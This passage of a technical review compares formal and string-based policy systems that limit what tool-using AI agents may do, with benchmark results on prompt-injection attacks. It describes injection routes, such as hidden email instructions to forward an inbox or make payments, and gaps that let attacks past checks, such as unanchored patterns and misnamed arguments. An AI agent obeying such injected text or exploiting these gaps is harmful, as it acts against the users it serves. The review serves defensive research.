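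This enforces both parts of Brooker's refund policy, but only within one task. Sapien writes a new policy for every task, so it wouldn't stop a user from asking for another refund on the same order the next day.

Regular expressions can therefore work for writing agent rules. The refund patterns failed because they matched the characters of an amount. Sapien applies regular-expression operators to calls after software has parsed their arguments, and it checks the amount with a numerical comparison. The text of a saved result can still cause errors, as when one generated policy required a hotel's name in the wrong form.

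Sapien loses one advantage of classical regular expressions: an algorithm can compare two of them. Researchers who want to analyse expressions over data usually allow only simple equality tests. Sapien allows any Python function, since it evaluates conditions only while the agent is running. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide in every case whether one Sapien policy permits more than another.

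### How Sapien keeps track of a task

Sapien turns each policy into a finite automaton, which has to store the saved results as well as its current state to determine what the agent may do next. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to forward an invoice from Acme to the accounts department and to reply to a question from Bob. The policy has two branches joined by shuffle, and each begins with an email search.

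1. The agent searches for "Bob". Both branches begin with a search, so this call could belong to either one. Sapien keeps both possibilities.
2. The agent searches for "Acme". Both branches have now had their search, and Sapien still has two possibilities, which assign the two results to opposite branches.
3. The agent asks to forward email number 9. The policy requires this email to be an Acme invoice from the search results in the forwarding branch. This is true in only one of the possibilities, so Sapien permits the call and discards the other.
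4. The agent replies to email number 7. Sapien checks the reply against the search for "Bob", which is the only assignment left.

This method lets the agent search in any order and use any search terms. Sapien updates its record only after a tool returns a result. If an agent made two refund calls at the same time, both might pass the check before either was recorded, as in AWS's example of the three transfers. The paper describes agents that make one call at a time, which avoids the problem.

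### Conditions that need a language model

Sapien uses a language model to write each policy. The model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions but none of the material that the agent later reads, so a malicious email can't influence the policy. Some requests don't contain enough information to write a suitable policy. If a user writes "do the tasks on my to-do list", the tools the agent needs depend on the contents of the list, which the model doesn't receive.

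For these requests, the policy can contain a deferred hole. At first, the agent may only open the page that the user named. Sapien then passes the page's contents to the policy-writing model, which writes another policy for the tasks listed there. If the page lists an invoice to forward and a document to summarize, the new policy permits those two tasks with fixed recipients.

An attacker who can edit the list can influence the new policy. *Sapien* argues that the user chose to trust the list, and that the attacker could have added a malicious task to it anyway. That trust is reasonable for a private list, but riskier if the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a stranger's letter.

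A condition can also be a yes-or-no question for a model judge. If the user asks the agent to email someone a summary of a document, the judge can compare the email with the document and decide whether the summary is accurate. The judge sees only those two texts, not the agent's whole history. An injection in the document might persuade the judge to answer yes, but the agent could still send only one email, and only to the person the user named.

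### What Sapien's experiments found

Google's researchers tested Sapien on two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks, to which they added 949 combinations of a task and an attacker's goal. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks and more than 600 tools but no attacks, so the researchers wrote 212, such as changing a rejected job candidate's result to "strong hire". They ran all of AgentDojo with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. To save money, they ran all of Toolathlon only with Gemini 3.8 Flash and tested the other three models on 20 of its tasks, with 40 attacks.

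The evaluation compared Sapien with an agent that had no policy and with an allowlist of tool names that a model wrote for each task. Such an allowlist is the most reliable kind of string rule, so this comparison is fairer to string rules than one with a denylist of text patterns would be.

In the security test, the researchers assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The test therefore didn't measure how often attacks gained control of the models. The researchers first checked whether the policy blocked a tool that the attack needed. On AgentDojo, they also checked whether it permitted the benchmark's own version of the attack. They then had another model search for a permitted sequence that would achieve the goal, and judged the remaining cases by hand.

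| Test | Attacks the allowlist blocked | Attacks Sapien blocked |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

An agent without a policy scores zero by definition, because nothing limits an attacker who controls it. The allowlist does well on AgentDojo, where an attack often needs a tool unrelated to the user's task. The researchers designed the Toolathlon attacks to use the tools that each task requires, so a list of tool names can't stop them. How much Sapien adds therefore depends on which kind of attack an agent is likely to face.

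The results also don't show how much of the improvement comes from rules about earlier actions. Sapien's policies limit both arguments and sequences, while the allowlists limit neither. A policy that checked each call's arguments but kept no history might have blocked many of the same attacks, but the researchers didn't test one. Sapien's policies also got a second model call to correct mistakes, and the allowlists didn't.

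Most of the attacks that got past Sapien depended on the meaning of text. On Toolathlon, another 16% of them succeeded because the policy was looser than necessary, often naming a folder or code repository instead of a particular file. On AgentDojo, one policy misspelt an argument's name, which left the real argument unrestricted. The researchers note that checking policies against the tools' schemas would catch this mistake, as Cedar's validator does.

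Sapien had little effect on how many tasks the agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy. In the 80 runs on the smaller Toolathlon set, agents with Sapien completed 43 tasks and agents without a policy completed 45, a difference too small to mean much. The allowlist did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon with every model except Claude Opus 5, where the two were equal.

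An allowlist can cause a task to fail because it permits or blocks each tool for the whole task. In one AgentDojo task, the user's instructions were in an email, and the model that wrote the allowlist blocked sending email as too dangerous. The task failed because the instructions asked for a reply. Sapien permitted a reply only to the sender, and only after the agent had read the email.

Agents often recovered when Sapien blocked a call. On the full Toolathlon benchmark, they resolved 84% of the blocks within one further attempt. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 blocked calls led to a permitted one. When agents failed to recover, it was usually because the task required the blocked call and there was no other way to do it.

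The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien, 577 with the allowlist and 548 with no policy. Writing the policy took 148 seconds, while each check without a model judge took less than a millisecond. In these tests, tracking earlier actions added almost no time, and nearly all the delay came from using a language model to write a new policy for each task. A company could avoid this delay by writing its policies in advance.

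The researchers have no proof that a generated policy matches what the user wanted. They call this requirement an informal "invariant". If a user asks for a reply to Bob and the inbox contains emails from two people called Bob, Sapien permits a reply to either, even if one of them is an attacker. Sapien also can't make an agent finish its work, and it doesn't stop an agent from leaking information through the timing or order of permitted calls.

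## Experiments on enforcing formal rules

Sapien's experiments tested the policy enforcement engine together with the language model that wrote the policies. Tests of rules that people write in advance give clearer evidence about enforcement alone. Researchers have tested such rules in several systems, but each group designed the system it tested, and one group had a model write most of the rules.

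### One policy written three ways

ToolGuardian deals with malicious tools as well as misused ones. A tool from a public repository can have a harmless description and hidden code that sends the user's files to a stranger. ToolGuardian gathers evidence about each tool and turns it into facts, such as "this tool can reach the network". It applies rules to these facts to decide whether to admit the tool, and again to decide whether to allow each call.

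The rules use answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which an author writes facts and rules and a solver works out what follows from them. *ToolGuardian* gives this example:

```
deny(Tool) :-
  capability(Tool, shell_exec),
  network_access(Tool).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and", so the rule denies any tool that can both run shell commands and reach the network. A rule can also put `not` before a statement, which makes that condition true when the solver can't derive the statement, so an author can write that a workflow is unsafe unless someone has declared an exception.

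One test scenario needs such a rule. An agent reads customer records from a database and then updates a project page on GitHub. Both tools are honest and the task permits each call, but the update could carry the records to an outside service. Simplified, the rule reads:

```
block(Workflow) :-
  before(Workflow, A, B),
  sensitive_read(A),
  external_update(B),
  not allowed_flow(Workflow).
```

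ToolGuardian's designers also wrote the same policy as ordinary Python code with risk scores and conditions, and as instructions to an open-weight language model. Given the same facts, all three versions produced the correct decision in all 20 scenarios, of which 12 had a single tool call and eight had several steps.

The designers next removed parts of the policy. Without its rules about combinations of calls, the Python version still judged each individual call correctly but allowed four unsafe workflows. The language model, given the facts but not the explicit rules, blocked four permitted scenarios and allowed one forbidden one. In this test, the results depended on whether the policy had a rule about combinations, not on the language used to express it.

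The test of which tools to admit gave a similar result. It used eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones and added evidence in stages. For each version, the table lists the number of malicious tools rejected, then the number of harmless tools rejected.

| Evidence | Answer set programming | Python | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| Also the tool's calls to the operating system | 5 and 0 | 5 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
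| Also its effects in a trial run | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| Also its source code | 7 and 2 | 8 and 5 | 7 and 2 |

The three versions had identical scores when given evidence from a trial run. Source code exposed one or two more malicious tools but also made harmless tools look dangerous. For example, two versions rejected a harmless terminal tool because its code could run other programs and capture the screen. The scores also don't reflect the inconvenience of restrictions, which the logic version placed on every harmless tool it admitted.

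The designers call the solver's running time negligible but give no figure. The language model read about 2,700 tokens, or pieces of text, for each decision about a scenario. The logic version mostly took human work, because someone had to choose the vocabulary, write the rules and add exceptions for legitimate uses.

The designers developed the 20 scenarios and the rules together, and they acknowledge that the perfect scores mainly confirm that the rules work as intended. The test measured decisions on prepared scenarios, so it gives no task completion rate. The Python version read the same structured facts as the logic version, so the test didn't evaluate string rules either.

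### Limits on tool arguments

Progent limits both the tools an agent can call and the arguments it can use. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe rules that either allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions. In a simplified form of their notation, a rule for the refund desk might read:

```
allow issue_refund when { order_id == "12345" and amount < 500 }
```

As in Cedar, a forbid rule overrides any rule that allows a call, and calls are denied by default. Each rule can specify what happens after a call is blocked. Unless a rule specifies otherwise, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else.

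Progent's rules can compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list and measure the length of a list. They can also match text against a regular expression, so Progent still uses string rules. It stores its rules in JSON Schema, where a pattern can match any part of a string, so a pattern such as `@ourshop\.com` without a `$` at the end would also allow email to an address at `ourshop.com.badguy.com`. Many of the sample rules avoid this risk by requiring the whole argument to equal one value, such as the name of the only person who may receive a message.

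A Progent condition can't look up what a customer paid, because it can refer only to constants and to the call's own arguments. Instead, the policy can change while the agent works. Suppose the agent looks up the order and learns that the customer paid 300 dollars. A language model can then propose a new limit of `amount <= 300`. Before the change takes effect, an SMT solver compares the two versions, as Cedar's tools do, by looking for a call that only the new one allows:

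```
order_id = "12345"  and  amount <= 300
  and  not (order_id = "12345"  and  amount < 500)
```

Nothing satisfies this formula, so the change only narrows the policy and Progent applies it automatically. If a malicious email led the model to propose a 5,000-dollar limit, the solver would find a refund, such as 600 dollars, that only the new policy allows, and Progent would then require approval. Shi and colleagues prove that the set of permitted calls can never grow without approval, whatever the model proposes.

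Their main experiment used AgentDojo. They wrote a fixed policy that allowed harmless tools for reading information, and a model wrote and updated the remaining rules for each task. Both the agent and the policy writer ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent. The researchers' charts show that the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. They don't report how much time the checks and extra model calls added.

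This low rate came from the rules the model wrote. The solver's check contributed almost nothing, because the researchers had Progent approve every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. Even without updates, the first policy for each task, written before the agent had read any untrusted text, reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the policies, but the researchers assumed that the reviewer would recognise and reject a malicious address.

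Only the second experiment, on Agent Security Bench (ASB), a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, tested entirely hand-written rules. Attacks succeeded in 70.3% of cases without a defence, 3.9% with model-written rules and none with hand-written ones. Most failures of the model-written rules involved an attacker's tool whose name and description resembled those of a legitimate tool. Shi and colleagues doubt that even a person could tell the two apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. The hand-written rules' perfect score therefore depends on information the model didn't have, so it isn't evidence that people write better rules from the same information.

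*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people easily get wrong. It also warns that malicious text in a tool's results could lead Progent to relax its rules. The solver's check addresses this second problem if the person who approves expansions reads them carefully. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a user would have few requests to read.

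### A trigger, a check and a response

AgentSpec has a different kind of rule, which names an event, a condition to check when the event occurs, and a response. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give an example for an agent that controls a robotic arm:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

AgentSpec stops the robot if it is about to pour a liquid onto something that shouldn't get wet. Its other possible responses are to ask the user, run a prepared action or have the language model reconsider its plan. A refund desk could use the same form of rule to send any refund of 500 dollars or more to a manager. If no rule applies, AgentSpec allows the action, whereas Progent blocks it.

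AgentSpec's grammar covers only this outer structure. Each condition is the name of a Python function, which can check anything, including text. The function in the pouring rule compares the target with a list of permitted objects, such as houseplants. For an agent that writes programs, Wang and colleagues suggest detecting file deletion by searching the code for text such as `os.system("rm")`. This is a substring rule inside a formal one, and it would miss a program that deletes the same files with Python's `shutil.rmtree`.

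The researchers first tested hand-written rules on RedCode-Exec, a benchmark that asks an agent to write and run risky programs. It has 25 risk categories with 30 requests each, and the researchers wrote one rule for each category. Their counts total 422 programs that the agent tried to run, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in two categories, where the researchers found that the agent hadn't written the flaw it was asked for. The rules caught 91% of the remaining programs.

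The researchers inspected all 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless. All the requests in the benchmark are risky, so the test can't measure how often the rules would interrupt a programmer's ordinary work.

The test with the robotic arm used SafeAgentBench, which pairs dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, with safe ones, such as pouring it onto a houseplant. The agent carried out none of the dangerous instructions with rules, compared with up to 79% without them, depending on the type of hazard. It still completed 54.26% of the safe tasks with rules, compared with 58.62% without, so the rules didn't simply block everything. One rule about pouring covered 96 of the 250 dangerous scenarios, which suggests that the benchmark is less varied than its size implies.

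In a third test, AgentSpec kept a simulated self-driving car within traffic law in all eight scenarios, using rules taken from earlier research. All three tests compared AgentSpec with an agent that had no rules.

Checking the conditions took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for the programming agent and 1.11 for the robot, and loading a rule took 1.42. On average, the programming agent needed 25.4 seconds to finish a task and the robot needed 9.82. The millisecond figures exclude the time a user takes to answer, which would often be much longer.

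Because rules can fit a benchmark too closely, Wang and colleagues used a tenth of the risky cases to develop rules and the rest to test them. This guards against rules that match only particular examples, but the development and test cases come from the same 25 categories. No rule would cover a kind of risk that the benchmark leaves out, so AgentSpec would permit it.

### Deciding by the origin of data

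A policy can avoid the weakness of filters that look for suspicious phrases by using only the text's source, not its wording. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, do this by attaching labels to data.

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers designed, has two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define how labels combine when an agent uses two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, to produce a third:

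- The result is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted.
- A person may read the result only if that person may read both *x* and *y*. In symbols, readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

Suppose Maya and Ben may read a customer's file, while Ben and a supplier may read a delivery note. If an email draws on both, only Ben may receive it.

FIDES checks these labels before a tool call runs, using policies that don't depend on recognising an attack. One policy permits a call with real consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced it. Another permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read all the data in it.

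A language model mixes together everything it reads, so once untrusted text enters the conversation, FIDES has to treat everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES can keep the text out of the conversation by storing it under a name and showing the model only the name.

Suppose Maya asks an agent to summarize her three latest emails and send the summary to Ben. One email contains a hidden instruction to forward her whole inbox to a stranger. For this task, which is adapted from Costa and colleagues, the table tracks the conversation's integrity label in a simple agent and in FIDES.

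| Step | Simple agent with labels | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Maya makes her request | trusted | trusted |
| `read_emails` returns three untrusted emails | untrusted, because the model reads them | trusted, because the model sees only the name `#emails` |
| The agent needs a summary | untrusted, and the same model writes it | trusted, because a second model writes it and FIDES stores it as `#summary` |
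| The agent calls `send_message` to Ben | the policy blocks the call | the policy permits the call |

The block in the second column protects Maya's inbox, but the policy would block the message even if all three emails were harmless. In FIDES, the main model chose the tool and the recipient without reading the emails, so both are trusted. The contents of `#summary` are still labeled untrusted, which the policy accepts for the text of a message but not for its recipient. The hidden instruction could make the second model write a false or empty summary, but it couldn't make that model forward the inbox, because it has no tools.

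Sometimes the agent's next step depends on what an email says. If Maya asks the agent to create a calendar event for any meeting request, the main model has to know whether the email contains one. FIDES can limit the second model to answering yes or no and show the main model only the answer. A stranger might influence the answer, but a yes or no can't carry a new instruction to the main model. Whether this is safe depends on what the answer controls. If a "yes" to "Does this customer deserve a refund?" led directly to a payment, a customer could get the money by fooling the second model once.

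Labels also allow a narrower rule than the Dogwood policy that blocks all email to outsiders after the agent has read a customer's file. If FIDES keeps the file's contents under a name, the agent can still write to a supplier about a late delivery. The narrower rule blocks the email only if it includes data from the file.

The guarantee covers data that the agent copies or processes directly, but not everything a person could infer. For example, if the agent contacts the fraud team only when a customer's file contains a warning, anyone who sees it do so learns that the file contains one. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block too many useful actions.

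They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Simple agent, no policy | Simple agent, policy | FIDES, policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the simple agent and 21 succeeded against FIDES, whose model could still choose to read the hidden text. Enforcing the policy stopped every attack on both agents. Hiding the untrusted text allowed some tasks that the policy would otherwise have prevented.

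With GPT-4o, the completion rate in banking fell by almost half, although the researchers describe the loss of completed tasks as modest. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids by design. Other tasks failed because the model confused the names of stored data. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons longer before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Under the same policies, FIDES with o1 completed 16% more tasks on average than the simple agent. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that consulting a second model takes extra time, but they didn't measure how much.

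The score of zero successful attacks depends heavily on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. If an attack appeared in an email body, for example, all email bodies became untrusted. The policy therefore covered every place where an attack could appear. A company would have to decide for itself which data to trust, and the policy would not stop an attack through a source that the company wrongly trusted.

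FIDES also relies partly on checking text. One of its policies lets an agent that has read untrusted text send a Slack message if the message contains no web address.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, similarly divides work between two models. Tallam and Miller (2025) explain in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that one model turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of Python, while another handles untrusted text. Every value has a label that records where it came from and who may use it. Before each tool call, a Python function written for that tool checks the labels. A payment tool's function could reject an account number that came from an email, whatever the number was.

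CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, according to Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company and propose their own extensions to CaMeL. They estimate from typical response times that a request involving ten emails could take more than ten seconds because of the extra model calls. They also expect the policy functions to become inconsistent in a company with hundreds of tools, so they recommend writing them in a formal language such as Rego to make them easier to maintain. They did no experiment to test this.

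### What fixed tests leave out

The attacks in a benchmark usually stay the same whatever the defence, while a real attacker can study the defence first. Shi and colleagues partly addressed this by adding three kinds of attack aimed at Progent itself. One told the policy-writing model to allow every tool, another asked it to permit the tools the attack needed, and the third used software that searches automatically for effective wording. All three raised the attack success rate only slightly. However, they targeted the model that wrote the rules and didn't test for differences in how the checker and the tool read a call. None of the attacks described in the paper uses a repeated label in JSON or an unusual spelling of an identifier.

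The tests also involve few tools. ToolGuardian's test has 16, and AgentDojo has four simulated settings. A large company might have hundreds of tools from different suppliers, some with similar names, and similar names caused most of Progent's failures on ASB. Short tests can't show what happens after a year of new tools, staff changes and hurried exceptions, when it might matter most whether software can analyse the rules.

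Some results depend on the age of the models tested. In Progent's tests, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded in 39.9% of cases with GPT-4o but only 6.8% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025. Progent reduced the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.5%. The large improvements with GPT-4o are now mostly of historical interest, because a model that resists more attacks leaves fewer for the rules to stop. Sapien's researchers avoided this problem by assuming that the attacker already controlled the agent.

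Scoring causes further uncertainty. Both Shi and colleagues and Costa and colleagues found that AgentDojo sometimes counted an attack as successful even though the defence had blocked it, and they corrected these cases by hand. The corrections seem reasonable, but each team was scoring its own defence. Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks that persuade an agent to choose a different legitimate hotel, because Progent doesn't try to stop an attacker from influencing a choice among permitted options.

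### The missing comparison

The experiments on ToolGuardian, Progent, AgentSpec, CaMeL, FIDES and Sapien compare formal rules with no rules, model-based defences, allowlists of tool names, or the same policy in another notation. None of them gives the same agent the same tasks and changes only whether the rules are formal or string-based, which would be necessary to find out whether formal rules work better.

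Allowlists use exact string matching. AgentDojo includes one such allowlist, the tool filter, in which a model chooses the tools that a task needs and removes the others before the agent starts. In tests by Costa and colleagues, it reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20. Shi and colleagues found that it stopped fewer attacks than Progent and blocked more legitimate tasks, because it can only permit or remove a whole tool.

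This comparison shows the value of checking arguments as well as tool names. A string rule can check arguments too, so the comparison doesn't show that a formal language is needed. If a Progent rule allows messages only to `alice`, an exact match on the recipient would make the same decision. The tool filter also hides the removed tools from the agent while it plans, whereas Progent lets the agent request a forbidden call and then explains the block.

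ToolGuardian's experiment is better suited to comparing formal rules with string matching, because it kept the facts and scenarios fixed while changing how the policy was written. A fourth version of the policy, with patterns that matched the raw text of each call, would have come close to making that comparison. For a fair result, both kinds of rule would need the same default, and the people writing them would need equal time and no knowledge of the attacks. The researchers would also have to count false blocks and the hours spent writing and repairing rules.

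Formal policies and string matching might do equally well on AgentDojo's existing attacks. Many of those attacks try to send money or data to an obviously wrong recipient, which an exact-match rule can stop. The two would be more likely to differ on tasks that depend on amounts, dates or running totals, and against attackers who could read the rules and choose how to write their values.

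## Translating written rules into formal policies

Most companies already have rules that an agent should follow, but they are in manuals written for staff. Each sentence has to become a rule that software can run, and several systems now use a language model for this translation. The resulting policy can be valid, fit the schema and pass every analysis, but still enforce something the company didn't intend.

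### What a sentence leaves open

Vague words are the easiest problem to spot. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* advises administrators to replace "when the amount is reasonable" with a figure, such as less than $10,000. The guide also lists "Allow processing refunds under $500" as incomplete, because it leaves out who may process them.

Staff fill other gaps in written rules without noticing. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* points out that "no more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by each caller or three from each account. A policy language can express either limit, but the written rule doesn't specify which one the company wants.

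A rule can also depend on a fact that is hard to obtain. The airline policy in τ²-bench lets customers cancel a flight if they have travel insurance that covers their reason. Software can look up whether a customer has insurance, but it also needs the customer's reason for canceling and a list of the reasons covered. Yu and colleagues, who built NOMOS, wrote rules by hand to measure how often agents broke this policy, but the rules didn't check the reason.

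The same policy requires the agent to list the details of any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes". The hand-written rules required a separate yes for each change. The researchers also used another language model to check 160 calls from the airline and retail tests, and it accepted one yes for a whole list of changes. Its results differed from those of the rules on 77 calls. Different readings of the confirmation clause caused 43 of these differences, and factual errors by the model caused another 30. For example, it rejected some changes because a flight might already have departed, although every flight on the booking was in the future.

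### How NOMOS writes rules

NOMOS first splits a policy document into clauses. A language model then proposes rules for each clause, ordinary software checks them, and NOMOS saves the rules that pass with the sentences they came from. Because the model's answers vary, NOMOS runs it five times and keeps the rules that appear in most runs.

The model can only choose conditions from a vocabulary that people prepared in advance. The vocabulary has 34 conditions for the three τ²-bench domains, such as "the cabin is basic economy" or "the user has confirmed", and each has its own code. The model connects a clause to a condition and to the tools it should govern.

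A *forbidden* rule blocks a call while its condition is true, and a *precondition* blocks a call until its condition is true. The two differ most when a fact is missing. If NOMOS has no record of a confirmation, a precondition that requires one blocks the call. A forbidden rule lets the call through when a fact is missing, much as Cedar ignores a `forbid` policy that produces an error. NOMOS therefore uses preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

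NOMOS takes its facts only from tool call results and what the user writes. It never records the agent's own claims, so an injected instruction can't satisfy a rule by getting the agent to say that the user has approved a transfer. However, NOMOS treats the data in tool results as true. If a rule permits payments to anyone in the account's history, an attacker could become a permitted recipient by sending the user a small payment. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and their tests didn't include such an attack.

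Before NOMOS enforces a rule, it checks the rule against the tools' schemas and two tables. One table lists the tools that can make each condition true, and the other lists the arguments each condition reads. These checks found many proposed rules that named real tools but couldn't work properly.

| Defect | Airline, 79 proposals | Retail, 53 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks a tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
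| The rule requires confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and NOMOS can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |

The login rule that blocked its own login tools belongs in the first row. NOMOS repaired some of these proposals, rejected others and merged duplicates, leaving ten airline rules and five retail rules. When the researchers turned off all the checks in a separate test, eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules couldn't function. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes.

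A rule that uses the wrong argument name can fail without any visible sign. In rules for AgentDojo, the model applied a condition that reads an argument called `recipient` to an email tool whose argument is called `recipients`, so the rule never blocked anything. On the Slack tasks, similar mismatches let 14.3% of attacks succeed, and a check on argument names reduced this to zero.

### The basic-economy rule

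One clause in the airline policy reads "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." NOMOS turned it into this rule, shown here in a simplified layout:

```
id:         AIR-AUTO-FBD-03
type:       forbidden
condition:  cabin_is_basic_economy
tool:       update_reservation_flights
clause:     "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
```

The rule passed every check. Its condition is in the vocabulary, the tool exists and accepts the reservation number that the condition reads, and no other rule contradicts it.

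Suppose a customer with a basic-economy ticket asks to fly a day later. The agent looks up the reservation, and NOMOS records the cabin from the result. When the agent calls `update_reservation_flights`, the rule's condition is true, so NOMOS blocks the call and returns an error with the rule's name and the text of the clause. The agent can then explain the refusal or offer something else.

Now suppose the customer wants to keep the same flights and pay for a better cabin. Another clause in the policy permits this, even for basic economy. The agent has to use the same tool for both requests, so the rule blocks the upgrade too. The researchers reviewed refusals in otherwise successful conversations and found four such false blocks.

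The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so ten of the 234 violations they counted for the undefended agent were cabin-only changes. Removing these would lower the agent's violation rate only from 66.3% to 63.5%. The more serious problem is that comparing the generated rule with the hand-written one couldn't reveal the mistake, because both contained it.

### What the rules prevented and what they cost

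With NOMOS, the share of state-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail tasks. If one "yes" can approve several changes, the drop is from 36.8% to 2.6% in airline tasks and from 13.6% to 5.3% in retail tasks.

With NOMOS, the airline agent also made far fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, but it completed 47.6% of tasks, compared with 39.2% without NOMOS. That difference could be due to chance, but the agent was clearly better at completing the same task in two, three or four trials. In retail, the agent completed 50.2% of tasks with NOMOS and 52.4% without it, which isn't a significant difference.

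AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page of rules for each of its four settings. The table gives results for the same 26-billion-parameter agent. Yu and colleagues measured its performance on ordinary tasks without an attack.

| Setting | Successful attacks, without and with NOMOS | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% and 0.0% | 79.2% and 70.8% |
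| Slack messages | 70.5% and 0.0% | 90.5% and 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% and 3.6% | 75.0% and 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% and 0.0% | 87.5% and 65.0% |

The Slack rules stopped every attack but made the agent nearly useless, because they let it contact only people, channels and addresses that the user had named. A user who asks for a summary of the article Bob posted hasn't named the article's address, so the agent can't open it. The written rule itself was too strict for the job, so the problem didn't come from translating it.

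Some of NOMOS's checks also compare text. To decide whether a user requested a change, it looks for verbs such as "update" and "pay". In one test, a user asked the agent to "add an event", and NOMOS blocked the legitimate calendar entry because the request contained none of the listed verbs. In another test, a user's request included a numbered list. NOMOS treated the numbers as file identifiers that the user had named, and let the agent follow an attacker's instruction to delete files 1 and 2.

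The banking rules allow payments to anyone in the account's history. In 8 of 288 attack tests, the agent responded to an injected instruction by paying someone already in the history. AgentDojo counted these as failed attacks because the attacker didn't get the money, but the user hadn't asked for the payments.

The researchers also ran Progent, whose model writes a policy from each user's request, on the banking tasks. Attacks succeeded in 5.6% of cases, and the agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks. Most of the successful attacks involved requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't name the recipient's account. A rule from a company document can restrict such a payment even when the request has too little detail to do that. Yu and colleagues work for the company that owns NOMOS. The company has published the rules but not the program, so outsiders can't fully repeat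 these tests.

### A rule about car windows

Some written rules require an action instead of forbidding one. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) describes such a rule for a car's voice assistant. When the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must close every window that is more than 20% open.

At the start of a conversation, a language model splits the car's policy into separate rules and turns some of them into a form that software can run. Simplified, the window rule becomes:

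```
triggered by:  set_air_conditioning
read:          get_vehicle_window_positions
fields:        window_*_position
condition:     > 20
then require:  open_close_window(<window>, 0)
```

Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are at 0% and 10%. The assistant proposes turning on the air conditioning. Before the call runs, the software finds two windows more than 20% open and returns the missing calls to close them. The assistant adds these calls to its plan. The software then calculates the window positions under the new plan and finds none above 20%.

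The asterisk in `window_*_position` is a wildcard, so the rule uses string matching. But it matches the names of fields in the tool's results, which the car's developers chose, and then compares each position as a number, so neither the user nor an attacker can get around it by rewording a request. The rule would miss a window whose field name didn't fit the pattern, such as `sunroof_position`, but the developers could find that mistake by checking the list of fields.

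The researchers entered their system in a competition based on CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants. The system ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and attempted 30 hidden tasks three times each.

| Measure | System with compiled rules | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed in all three attempts | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Tasks completed at least once | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Average success in one attempt | 66.7% | 60.0% |
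| Tokens per attempt | 362,000 | 82,000 |
| Seconds per turn | 19.2 | 3.2 |

The first row is the competition's main measure, where the difference is one task. The system tied for ninth to eleventh place among 21 entries. The result also doesn't show how much the compiled rules helped, because the system included 25 other checks and a second model that reviewed uncertain cases.

It did best on tasks that tested whether the assistant would make up information or abilities it didn't have, and succeeded in 90% of attempts. Software can check directly whether an identifier appeared in an earlier result. It succeeded in 50% of attempts on ambiguous requests. Software can confirm that the assistant asked a question and the user agreed, but can't tell whether the assistant should have asked. The checks also had no effect on tasks that no compiled rule covered.

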